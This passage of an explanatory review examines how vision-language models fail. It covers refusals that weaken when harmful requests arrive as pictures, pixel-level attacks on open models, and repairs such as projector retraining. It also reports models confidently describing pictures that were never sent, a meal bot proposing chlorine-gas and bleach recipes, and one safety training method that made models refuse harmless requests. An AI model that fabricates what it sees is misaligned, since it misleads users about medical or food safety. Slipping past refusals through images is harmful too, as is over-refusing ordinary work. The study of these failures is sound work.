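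The researchers found that in Qwen2.5-VL, 92 percent of harmful typed requests lay past the threshold, but only 43 percent of the versions with pictures did. The share fell from 89 to 52 percent in Llama 3.2 Vision and from 32 percent to zero in LLaVA-1.5.

The researchers also tested whether the direction controls refusals. For each model, they took 50 harmless requests with pictures and pushed the summaries along the direction by the threshold amount. The models refused between 68 and 92 percent of these requests. An equally strong push the opposite way produced refusals in at most 8 percent of cases, and a push at right angles in at most 18 percent. So a direction derived entirely from text can also switch on refusals when there is a picture. The mechanism for refusing still worked after vision was added, but harmful pictures mostly failed to trigger it.

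The threshold is only approximate. LLaVA-1.5 refused 42 percent of the harmful typed requests, though only 32 percent lay past the threshold, while Qwen2.5-VL refused a smaller share than lay past it. The pushes also show that this direction can cause a refusal, but there may be other causes. Still, the VLSBench results are consistent with a mechanism that is intact but inactive. When Hu and colleagues added a typed safety reminder to 500 of their requests, LLaVA-1.5's safety rate rose from 7 to 45 percent with no change to the model.

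These summaries describe whole requests, but in *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined individual visual tokens in Qwen2-VL. They measured how closely each token's direction matched those of words for dangers, such as violence, in the model's vocabulary. When a jailbreak succeeded, the visual tokens were less similar to the danger words than when the model refused. The difference was small in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones. This is suggestive, but the successful and failed jailbreaks used different pictures, and those in the successful ones may have shown the harm less plainly.

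The projector, which converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, is a likely cause. If it puts the tokens for harmful pictures in the wrong place, retraining it alone should restore the refusals. When Zhang and colleagues retrained only the projector, the average refusal rate of the four open models on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38 to 71 percent. Restoring the remaining refusals may require adjusting the language model too.

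The 38 percent is best compared with the other results for repairs, not with the figures in the table above. Untreated LLaVA-1.5 refused 25 percent of the requests with pictures in the comparison of repairs, but less than 1 percent in the table, though the requests came from the same collection.

### More pictures than anyone can test

A picture at LLaVA-1.5's input size contains 338,688 color values, and each can take 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The number of possible pictures is

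$$256^{338{,}688} \approx 10^{815{,}600}$$

Most of these would look like noise, but changing each value in the refrigerator photo by at most one level still gives about 10 to the power of 161,600 versions that a person could not tell apart.

Like pictures, text allows more combinations than anyone can test. The important difference is that a picture's color values can change by tiny steps, while a word can only be swapped for another word. Someone who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes make a particular answer more likely and keep making them. The resulting picture may look harmless to people but still change what the model does.

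However, pixel changes made for one model often fail on others, so commercial models, whose developers keep the weights secret, are less exposed to this attack. The number of possible pictures also can't explain the failures described so far. MM-SafetyBench uses ordinary pictures and printed words that nobody tuned to a particular model, and the Bing Chat user got past a refusal without any calculation. But there are too many possible pictures for developers to fix the problem by listing bad ones in advance.

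### Turning the picture into words

Describing a picture in words may help a model that refuses more reliably in text. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) presented an early method for doing this. The model answers the request as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the picture and answers again, using the description instead of the picture. The method requires no training because it relies on the language model's existing refusals. For LLaVA-1.5, the paper reports safety improvements of 37.6 percent on one part of MM-SafetyBench and 71.3 percent on the VLSafe collection, with no loss on standard tests of ability.

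The larger gain was on VLSafe, one of the four collections in which Hu and colleagues found that the typed text already reveals nearly everything harmful in the picture. A model may therefore become safer on this test just because the picture is gone, whatever the description contains.

Later tests were less favorable. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to MM-SafetyBench, three of the four open models refused less often than they had without it. LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate fell from 25 to 16 percent. Refusals may be an unfair measure, since a second answer can be safe without refusing, but in those three models the share of answers that a classifier judged harmless also fell or barely changed. The method did better on a set of jailbreaks, where refusals rose in all four models.

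Hu and colleagues tried a simpler version in which captions always replaced the pictures. On 200 of their requests, Qwen2-VL's safety rate rose from 16.0 to 22.5 percent, but InternVL2.5's fell from 17.0 to 11.5 percent. Qwen2-VL did best, at 29.5 percent, when it got neither picture nor caption. Two-thirds of those safe answers were refusals, and the model may have refused some requests because a question about a missing picture makes little sense.

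The approach also has drawbacks that a safety score doesn't measure. Checking an answer, writing a description and answering again all take time. A description also leaves out most of the picture, much as shrinking the refrigerator photo loses the date on the milk. If the dangerous detail is small, the description may omit it, and the second answer will be no safer than the first. Using descriptions only after a suspicious answer lets ordinary users keep the detail in their pictures, but the method then depends on the model detecting that its first answer was harmful.

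### Correcting the model's internal representations

Risk Awareness Injection keeps the picture and alters some of its visual tokens. Wang and colleagues start with words for different risks and look up the list of numbers that the language model uses for each. They compare every visual token with every risk word. When the similarity exceeds a set level, they add some of the risk word to the token:

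$$h' = h + \sum_{k} s_k \frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert}$$

The original visual token is h, and h′ is the corrected one. Each u is the list for a risk word, scaled here to a standard length, and s is the similarity between that word and the token. The sum includes only the words that passed the set level. For example, a token from a picture of a weapon would move toward the word "violence", which could then trigger the language model's existing refusals. The correction happens once, before the first layer, and requires no retraining.

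The researchers found that changing 0.5 to 1 percent of the visual tokens was enough to make jailbreaks succeed less often. In LLaVA-1.5, that would be about three to six of 576 tokens. Changing more tokens added little safety and lowered scores on a perception test. Changing tokens in deeper layers also harmed perception.

The paper reports that the method greatly reduces jailbreaks with almost no loss of ability, but its main comparison is hard to rely on. For one model, DeepSeek-VL, the jailbreak success rate with the correction is 15.3 percent of the original rate in every category, across six kinds of harm and three kinds of picture. The rival methods show fixed ratios too, such as 92 percent for the method that turns pictures into words. Separate measurements would normally vary more. The reason for the pattern is unclear, and the size of the benefit will remain uncertain until someone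 repeats the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues instead retrain the model so that harmful requests with pictures fall past the refusal threshold. One part of the training penalizes harmful requests for which δ is negative. Another penalizes requests that go too far past the threshold, because large shifts can make the model's output unreadable. This training alternates with a round that keeps harmless requests with pictures close to their original positions. The procedure used 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench.

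The four repaired models refused an average of 99.8 percent of the 772 harmful requests set aside for testing. They also refused nearly everything in VLGuard, which was not used in training. Their average scores on MMBench and MMStar, two tests of general ability, fell by only about 1.1 and 1.6 percent. Without the penalty for going too far, refusals stayed at 100 percent but MMBench scores dropped, so the penalty seems to protect the models' usefulness.

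Four other methods in the comparison also correct representations while the model is running, but they worked less well than Risk Awareness Injection and lowered general performance more. Their average refusal rates on MM-SafetyBench were 56 to 63 percent, and they cut MMBench scores by 21 to 32 percent. A rival training method reached a refusal rate close to 100 percent, but mainly by making the models refuse harmless requests as well.

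MMBench and MMStar can expose a model that refuses almost everything, but they are less suited to finding one that refuses harmless questions only on sensitive subjects, such as a parent's question about a bottle of medicine. The average refusal rate of 98.5 percent on jailbreaks also comes from a collection that Hu and colleagues had found to leak. The repair covers only harm that someone could also express in words, and a developer needs access to the model's weights to apply it.

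The repaired models held up fairly well against an attacker who knew how the repair worked. Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full access to each model and let it calculate pixel changes that would move a harmful request back across the threshold. These changes produced a harmful answer in at most 5 percent of cases. Directly altering the numbers inside the model succeeded in up to 30 percent of cases. Every figure in this test is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests only 20 attempts per model, too few to rule out occasional failures.

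### Did refusals carry over to speech?

Speech is a useful check on these explanations because text-based refusal training doesn't directly cover it either. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that handles text, pictures and sound in one network. OpenAI converted its existing typed safety tests into speech with a voice generator, played them to the model and graded transcripts of the spoken replies.

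The refusals carried over almost completely from text to speech. The model avoided unsafe replies in 95 percent of cases when the requests were typed and in 93 percent when they were spoken. It also correctly answered harmless requests at nearly the same rate, 81 percent in text and 82 percent in speech. A second set of results in the same card has higher scores, 99 percent for typed requests and 100 percent for spoken ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets, the typed and spoken scores differ by at most two points, whereas pictures lowered refusals by 22 to 41 points in the 2026 tests.

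The result suggests that refusals can carry over when a model gains a new kind of input. They probably carried over better to speech than to pictures because a spoken request contains the same words as the typed one, while a picture replaces some of the words with something the model has to interpret. GPT-4o also learned from text and sound together, so its internal representations of spoken and typed words may be similar. This is a guess, because OpenAI didn't examine those representations.

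Speech is also easier to filter than photos. OpenAI transcribes both sides of the conversation and runs its existing text classifier on the transcripts. A transcript keeps most of what matters in a spoken request, but extracting only the printed words from a photo can leave out almost everything.

The test used clear, artificial speech, and OpenAI acknowledged that real users have background noise, different intonations and other people talking over them. It tried 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in refusals between them. However, testers saw signs that poor recordings, noise, echoes and interrupting the model while it spoke weakened the safeguards. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures. Sound, like pixels, varies almost continuously, so it is similarly difficult to test every variation.

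Other risks came from the voice itself and had no counterpart in typed conversation. From March to June 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for such problems. The most striking was unauthorized voice generation, in which the model, in rare cases, unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The same ability could help a fraudster impersonate someone. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, recorded with actors, and added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice as the model speaks. If the voice deviates, the system ends the conversation. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, but it also cut off some legitimate conversations, especially in languages other than English.

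The model could also try to identify a speaker by voice. OpenAI trained it to refuse unless the recording itself makes clear who is talking or the words are a famous quotation. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83 to 98 percent, and proper answers to legitimate requests rose from 70 to 83 percent. About one in six legitimate requests still didn't get a proper answer.

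Users may also ask a model to guess a speaker's intelligence, beliefs or background from their voice. Such guesses are ungrounded inferences, because the sound doesn't justify them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these questions but to answer cautiously about things a voice can reveal, such as an accent. The model then responded correctly 84 percent of the time, up from 60 percent, a larger gain than for speaker identification but from a lower start. Erotic or violent speech may affect people more strongly than the same words on a screen. To prevent it, OpenAI relied on a filter that blocks the reply if the transcript of the request contains such language.

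Video combines the difficulties of pictures with those of sound. The last group of red teamers tried GPT-4o with live video in a phone app, but the system card has no separate safety scores for live video. In 2026 Wang and colleagues extended their work to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an open model that accepts video, and reported that harmful requests could succeed with video as well as still images. Given the doubts about their main comparison, this is better evidence that the weakness exists in video than of how common it is.

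## Wrong descriptions, and descriptions of missing pictures, 2023 to 2026

Most people who send a chatbot a photo mean no harm, and the failure they are most likely to encounter is a wrong answer. In one hypothetical case, a user sends a photo of a refrigerator containing ten eggs in a carton, a bowl of cooked rice, a carton of oat milk, a jar of pesto and a tub of yogurt half hidden behind the milk. The chatbot lists eggs, rice, almond milk, pesto and butter. It suggests fried rice with a spoonful of pesto, and adds that the rice is fresh and the pesto contains no nuts.

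### Four errors in one reply

The list omits the yogurt, partly because of the camera angle. The milk carton hides most of the tub, and the visible strip may cover only a few patches once the software has shrunk the photo. But models also miss things in plain view. A list of five items reads as naturally as a list of six, so nothing in the sentence prompts the model to add a sixth.

The model may have listed butter that isn't in the photo because butter is likely to appear in any list of a refrigerator's contents. The visual tokens should outweigh such expectations, but sometimes they don't, and the model names an item that is usually there instead of what the photo shows.

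Shrinking a photo can make small print illegible, and the model may then guess from the look of the carton and call oat milk almond milk. Models can misread larger print too. In 2023 OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4V sometimes merged two pieces of text that were close together in a picture into a term that didn't exist. The words on two jars are often that close on a crowded shelf.

The claims about the rice and the pesto have a different cause. The model may have recognized both foods correctly, but even a sharper photo wouldn't show how long the rice has stood there or whether the factory that filled the jar also handles peanuts. A second photo of the ingredient list would help with the pesto if the model reads it correctly. A photo can reveal mold on the rice, but the absence of visible mold doesn't establish that the rice is safe to eat.

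Both claims are hallucinations even if they happen to be true, since the picture doesn't support them. Users have trouble learning from these errors because a guess can turn out to be right. A cook who eats the rice and stays well will probably trust the chatbot more.

The errors also differ in severity, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't reflect. Leaving out the yogurt makes for a duller recipe, but a false assurance that the pesto is safe could kill someone with a nut allergy, since pesto usually contains nuts.

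### What testers found in 2023

Several of these errors appeared in the first tests of GPT-4V. Be My AI invented a dish when it described a menu to a blind tester. Be My Eyes' warning against using the assistant to check for allergens covers two errors, misreading an ingredient list and saying that food is free of allergens when no picture could show that.

Red teamers found the model unreliable at identifying dangerous things. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. It identified some toxic mushrooms correctly, but only occasionally. This may be more dangerous for a mushroom picker than constant failure, because a few right answers encourage people to rely on the next one. OpenAI concluded that nobody should use the model to identify dangerous compounds or foods.

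GPT-4V could misread the orientation of a medical scan and place a finding on the wrong side of the body, even if it had located the spot in the picture correctly. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the picture shows the left side of the body. The model also sometimes gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. OpenAI judged that version unfit for any medical function.

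The testers also noted that the model missed characters, overlooked mathematical symbols, and had trouble with positions and color codes. Experts found all of these errors by looking for them. OpenAI gave no rates, so the examples show that the errors happened but not how common they were. The model is also long out of date.

### A dangerous recipe without a photo

A chatbot can also recognize every ingredient and still suggest something dangerous. In the summer of 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered the Savey Meal-bot, a meal planner that used no photos, to help customers use up leftovers. Customers typed at least three ingredients on a website and got a recipe, according to Pekic in *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*.

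The first results to attract attention, such as an Oreo vegetable stir-fry, were merely unappetizing. Customers then began entering household products that weren't food. The planner suggested a drink it called "aromatic water mix", which would have produced chlorine gas, according to a Guardian passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Supermarket provides AI-driven meal planner and is disappointed by the internet* (2023). It also suggested "poison bread sandwiches" and a rice dish with bleach, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*.

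The planner received the product names as plain text and combined them as if they were food, so its error was in judgment, not in reading a label. The customers were provoking it, and nobody was likely to serve the results. But a photo of a kitchen shelf may well include a bottle of cleaner that the user never meant to enter as an ingredient. A photo-based planner could fail either by not recognizing the bottle or by recognizing it and still including the cleaner in a recipe.

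### Counting what is there or what is usual

To find out how often expectations override a picture, researchers needed pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. With an ordinary photo of a dog, they can't tell whether a model that answers "four legs" counted them or just recognized a dog.

Earlier tests had already raised doubts about how well the models see. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models were about 58 percent accurate on BlindTest, its set of simple visual tasks, and counted better when the objects were farther apart. A low score alone can't show whether a model saw the image poorly or relied too much on what it expected to see.

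In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered pictures of familiar things. The pictures showed birds with three legs, mammals with five, Adidas logos with four stripes and chessboards with missing pieces. People reviewed the pictures and discarded unclear ones. The researchers then asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

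All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they counted correctly an average of 17 percent of the time. They gave the right number of legs for 1 percent of the birds and 2.5 percent of the mammals. About three-quarters of all answers would have been right for the unaltered pictures.

Vo and colleagues showed each picture at three sizes, up to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, and resolution made little difference. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings helped to trigger the habitual answer. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. As the models reasoned for longer, accuracy on a subset of questions rose to about 40 percent and then declined. The models also made little use of their tools, such as the ability to enlarge part of a photo,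 which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the count of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most counts small because models count large groups poorly for other reasons. They tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with multiple-choice questions.

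| Who answered | Usual number (% correct) | Altered number (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |

The human scores slightly overstate how well individuals did. Twenty-five people answered each question after seeing the picture for a few seconds, and the researchers counted the majority's answer, which hides individual mistakes. Still, the altered pictures were clearly no harder for people to see.

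The best open model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (numbers set during training), scored 64.6 percent, well above Claude Sonnet 5. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77 percent of the time. If they had only miscounted, their errors would have been spread more evenly over the wrong options. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is counting.

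The expectation came mainly from the picture rather than the question. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognize, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. Telling the models that some pictures had unusual numbers also added 4.3 points. Models seem to recognize a rabbit, for example, and answer from the fact that rabbits have two ears, making little use of the ears in the picture.

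The researchers also examined the numbers inside some of the models and found that the information needed for the right answer was partly there. The models gave the relevant patches less weight when they answered wrong, and increasing that weight improved the answers. So for this kind of error, a better vision encoder may help less than training the language model to use what the encoder already supplies.

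Missing parts caused more trouble than extra ones. When a part was removed, the models gave the usual number 64 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 36 percent when parts were added. A model might count the ten eggs in the example as twelve because egg cartons commonly hold a dozen. Food was still one of the easier categories, with 78 percent correct on altered pictures. Insects and other bugs were the hardest, with 20 percent correct.

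These results may understate what the models can do, because their reasoning was switched off in the main comparison. Turning it on in four open models improved accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 17 percent from 2025, because the pictures were different and a model guessing at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right.

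Users rarely photograph anything as unusual as a five-legged dog, so a model that gives the usual answer will usually do well. It will do worst when the photo shows something unusual, which may be why the user took it. For example, someone who checks a familiar brand of crackers because the recipe may have changed needs the model to read the ingredients in the photo rather than repeat the old ones.

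The most recent figures for ordinary pictures come from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software. In October 2026, Roboflow's *OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's flagship model scored 80.2 percent at counting objects in real-world pictures, fifth among 63 models, and 89.6 percent at identifying things. More reasoning raised these scores to 81.1 and 92.7 percent. The model scored 95.9 percent at transcribing whole texts but only 60.9 percent at reading a single value from a picture, where more reasoning didn't help.

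A user who asks about the date on the milk wants a single value read. The low score on that task calls for some caution because it comes from one preliminary run, and the pictures may have been harder than those for transcription. The counting and identification scores are averages of three runs.

### Describing a picture that nobody sent

Sometimes a user asks about a photo the chatbot never received, because the upload failed without warning or the user forgot to attach it. The chatbot should ask for the photo, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often describe the missing picture instead.

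The researchers, all at Stanford University, wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and license plates. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no picture attached. GPT-5 then checked each reply. If the reply neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty, it counted as a mirage, a confident description of a picture that was never supplied.

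On average, the models produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The instruction usually improves answers about real pictures, but when there was no picture, it seems to have been one more sign that there was something to describe.

The descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. It also claimed that a nonexistent handwritten note was a reminder to check the milk's expiration date. When the researchers asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave supporting anatomical details.

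The design of these systems helps explain this. In a model like LLaVA-1.5, leaving out the picture removes 576 visual tokens from the input without replacing them. Given only a question about an X-ray, the language model continues with the text that usually follows such a question, a radiology report. Asadi and colleagues also suspect that training contributes. If a model can often get the right answer from the question alone, training that rewards right answers will also reward ignoring the picture. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't examine the inside of any model.

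The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical picture, including skin moles and heart tracings, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but it was outnumbered by the diseases together, which included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. A user whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a frightening diagnosis based on nothing. However, the researchers told the model that one picture was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which made a mirage more likely than a bare question would have.

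There are other reasons not to treat 60 percent as a precise figure. Each category had only ten questions, and GPT-5 judged its own replies as well as those of competing models. The researchers also added a sentence to some questions that might have made sense without a picture, telling the model to answer from the image. But the transcripts are hard to explain away. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?" without a photo, a model gave a Texas plate number, which no sensible reading of the question allows.

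### High scores without pictures

The same researchers asked how well models do on standard picture tests without the pictures. They used four models and six tests, three medical and three general, and defined a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}} \times 100\%$$

If a model gets 80 percent right with pictures and 60 percent without, its mirage score is 75 percent. The four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the pictures. Scores on individual tests ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical tests toward the top.

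Some of this is luck, which the mirage score doesn't subtract. VQA-RAD, one of the medical tests, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and a coin toss would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70 percent with the pictures, guessing by coin toss without them would give it a mirage score of about 71 percent.

Luck can't explain all the correct answers, though. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions, and its makers had removed those that text-only models could solve. Asadi and colleagues give counts for three models, which still got 45 to 50 percent right without the pictures. The researchers describe the questions as having four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent.

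A further experiment showed how much a test's wording can reveal about its answers. The researchers took a small language model that can't process pictures and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays. On questions held back for testing, it outscored all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had presumably learned how the questions were typically written and which answers were common. The radiologists had no such practice, so the result is evidence of a flaw in the test rather than of skill in reading X-rays.

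Test makers have long tried to find such questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the picture out. GPT-5.1, the only model they tried, scored lower on all three tests when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

They conclude that when the model proceeds as if there were a picture, it works differently and picks up clues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked the model to write out its reason for the answer, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whatever the explanation, a test maker who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the model can answer without the picture.

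The researchers' remedy, B-Clean, runs every model on a test without the pictures and removes each question that any model answered correctly. They applied it to three tests and three models. The accuracies without pictures in this table are calculated from the counts they report.

| Test and model | With pictures (%) | Without pictures (%) | With pictures, after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
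| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

These counts only partly match the paper's main claims. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 63 to 75 percent of their accuracy without pictures, roughly as reported, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55 percent. Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the models scored more from the text alone than the pictures added. But on MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32 percent without pictures, and the pictures added 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

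Cleaning removed about three-quarters of each test. It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the questions were answerable from the text. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA offer five options, so even a question that truly requires the picture has a one-in-five chance of a lucky guess from each model. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets it right, and the question goes, is

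$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^3 \approx 0.49$$

Nearly half of the good questions could disappear this way. Models tend to make similar guesses, which would lower the figure somewhat.

The steep falls in the last column are also easy to misread. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on MicroVQA, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing. This is probably because cleaning removes the questions that a model guessed correctly from the text alone. If the model gives the same answers with the picture, it will be wrong on most of the remaining questions. Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models included. Even those comparisons are close, since the two changes of rank involve gaps of one and two points on about 430 and 510 questions.

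The case against the usual scores still holds despite these objections. A developer who reports 76 percent on MMMU-Pro has shown that the model can answer most of the questions, but not how much it used the pictures. Hu and colleagues had found the same flaw in safety tests, where the typed text often revealed the harm in the picture. The difference between a model's scores with and without the pictures would be more informative than either score alone, and measuring it takes only one more run without them.

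### When a real upload goes missing

The tests on 200 questions used the interface that developers use to connect their own programs to a model. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the companies' chat apps flagged a missing picture more often, which suggests the apps have some added protection. A person who forgets to attach a photo in ChatGPT is therefore less likely to get a mirage than the 60 percent figure implies, though the researchers don't say by how much.

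The apps' protection against mirages was weak. When a message said a file was attached, mirages became about as common in the apps as in the developer interface. People naturally write such sentences, and some software adds them when it passes on a user's picture. If that software loses the picture but keeps the sentence, the model will probably describe a picture it never received.

The study didn't measure how often pictures go missing in practice, which also affects the risk. The models tested date from 2025, except perhaps the GPT-5.2 variants, and newer ones may behave differently. An invented description of a refrigerator's contents would do little harm, because a user who gets a recipe for salmon will know that there was no salmon. Someone who asks about a skin lesion or a scan can't check the answer so easily, and a blind user may be unable to check even the list of groceries.

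A program can guard against a lost upload by counting the attached files before it calls the model. For systems made of several models, Asadi and colleagues propose comparing each answer with the one the same model gives without the picture. If the two barely differ, the picture probably played no part. They report that this kind of check reduced mirages to zero in a system for heart images without making its diagnoses less accurate, even though the individual models still produced mirages.

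Ordinary users mostly do attach their photos, but a model might receive a photo and still answer as if it hadn't. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labeled the reply given with the picture as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as sound if, without the picture, the model said it couldn't answer.

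They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use the numbers inside the model to tell the two kinds of reply apart. To keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, they reworded each question several times and paired wordings that had led to different labels for the same picture. The basic probes, trained on these pairs and tested on other replies, were correct up to 81 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A classifier that used only the words of the replies did worse, by 13 to 22 points on VQA-RAD but by as little as one point on another test.

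Probes that used the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the picture reached 97 percent on VQA-RAD. The researchers had assigned the labels by comparing replies with and without the picture, so these probes had a large advantage and the score is less impressive than it looks.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. To judge which is likelier on a given test, they measured how much the wording of a question Q raises the probability of the correct answer a*, compared with an empty question:

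$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

For Ovis2.5, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. If the logarithms are natural, the wording alone typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less probable. The model still produced mirages on VQA-RAD, so the researchers think it must have relied on something other than the text.

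The two forms would require different repairs. Rewriting test or training questions to reveal less about the answer could reduce answers from text, but it wouldn't stop a model from forming false pictures. The evidence for the distinction is indirect, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. Getting the same answer with and without the picture doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture. A model asked the color of the milk will answer "white" either way, and on yes-or-no questions the two answers will often agree by chance. Settling the question would require altering the suspected false picture inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

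### Restoring a photo that was never attached

Chatbots that can generate pictures may even create the missing one. In June 2026, a request asking ChatGPT to restore an attached photo, with no photo attached, went viral on the social network X. ChatGPT often generated a picture anyway. Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that Google's Gemini did the same, and that both chatbots offered only generic apologies when asked about the results.

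The security firm Mindgard reported that many of ChatGPT's pictures were highly sexualized, according to The Indian Express. Mindgard's researchers also got violent and graphic scenes by making small changes to the request. They did not use the elaborate disguises that jailbreaks usually involve.

OpenAI's safeguards for its image generator help explain why such a plain request got through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes separate filters for the typed request and any picture the user supplies, and a final check of the generated picture before the user sees it. A polite request to restore a photo contains nothing for the text filter to block, and without an attachment there is no uploaded picture to check. If this system was in use at the time, only the final check could have stopped the pictures.

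As in the mirages, the chatbot treated the mention of a picture as if the picture existed. This had looked like a problem of accuracy, but here it led to harmful content. Someone who had forgotten to attach an old family photo could have received a disturbing picture without asking for one.

OpenAI said it had investigated the report and added safeguards against similar requests. It acknowledged that part of the problem was the reference to a picture ChatGPT had never received, and said it was working on having ChatGPT ask the user to upload the missing picture instead of generating one. The safeguards may block the worst pictures, but only asking for the upload would also help someone who forgot to attach a photo.

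## Guessing who is in a photo and where it was taken, 2023 to 2026

A photo sent to a chatbot may contain more than the user meant to share. Someone who photographs an open refrigerator to ask about dinner may also capture a partner's face, a prescription label, a school calendar and the street outside the kitchen window. The photo's metadata may also record when and where it was taken.

Software only has to read the information in the label, the calendar and the metadata. A face or a street usually has no caption, so someone has to recognize it or work it out from clues. People can do this with faces and places they know. A model trained on a vast number of web pictures can try it with places its user has never visited and, if the developer allows it, with people its user has never met.

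### Who is this?

In 2023 GPT-4V could name some people from a photo, but OpenAI made it refuse. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said in a Deccan Herald article that the model mainly recognized public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not his employees. It could also get names wrong, she said, and might mistake one famous technology executive for another.

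OpenAI trained the model to decline when a user asks who someone in a photo is or whether two photos show the same person. The second rule matters most for people who aren't famous, because a stalker could otherwise identify a stranger by comparing a snapshot with photos from social media profiles, even if the model didn't know the stranger's name.

OpenAI tested the refusals on public collections of celebrity photos, pictures of members of Congress, and photos of its own employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. The model refused more than 98 percent of the requests, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0 percent.

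The zero adds less than it seems to. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple choice with five options, so random guessing would normally score 20 percent. If the model answered at most 2 percent of the requests and guessed each time, it would be right in at most

$$0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.004$$

or 0.4 percent of cases, which rounds to zero. The score therefore reflects the refusals and doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to recognize anyone. The employees' photos were also an easy case, since the model could hardly have named most of them anyway.

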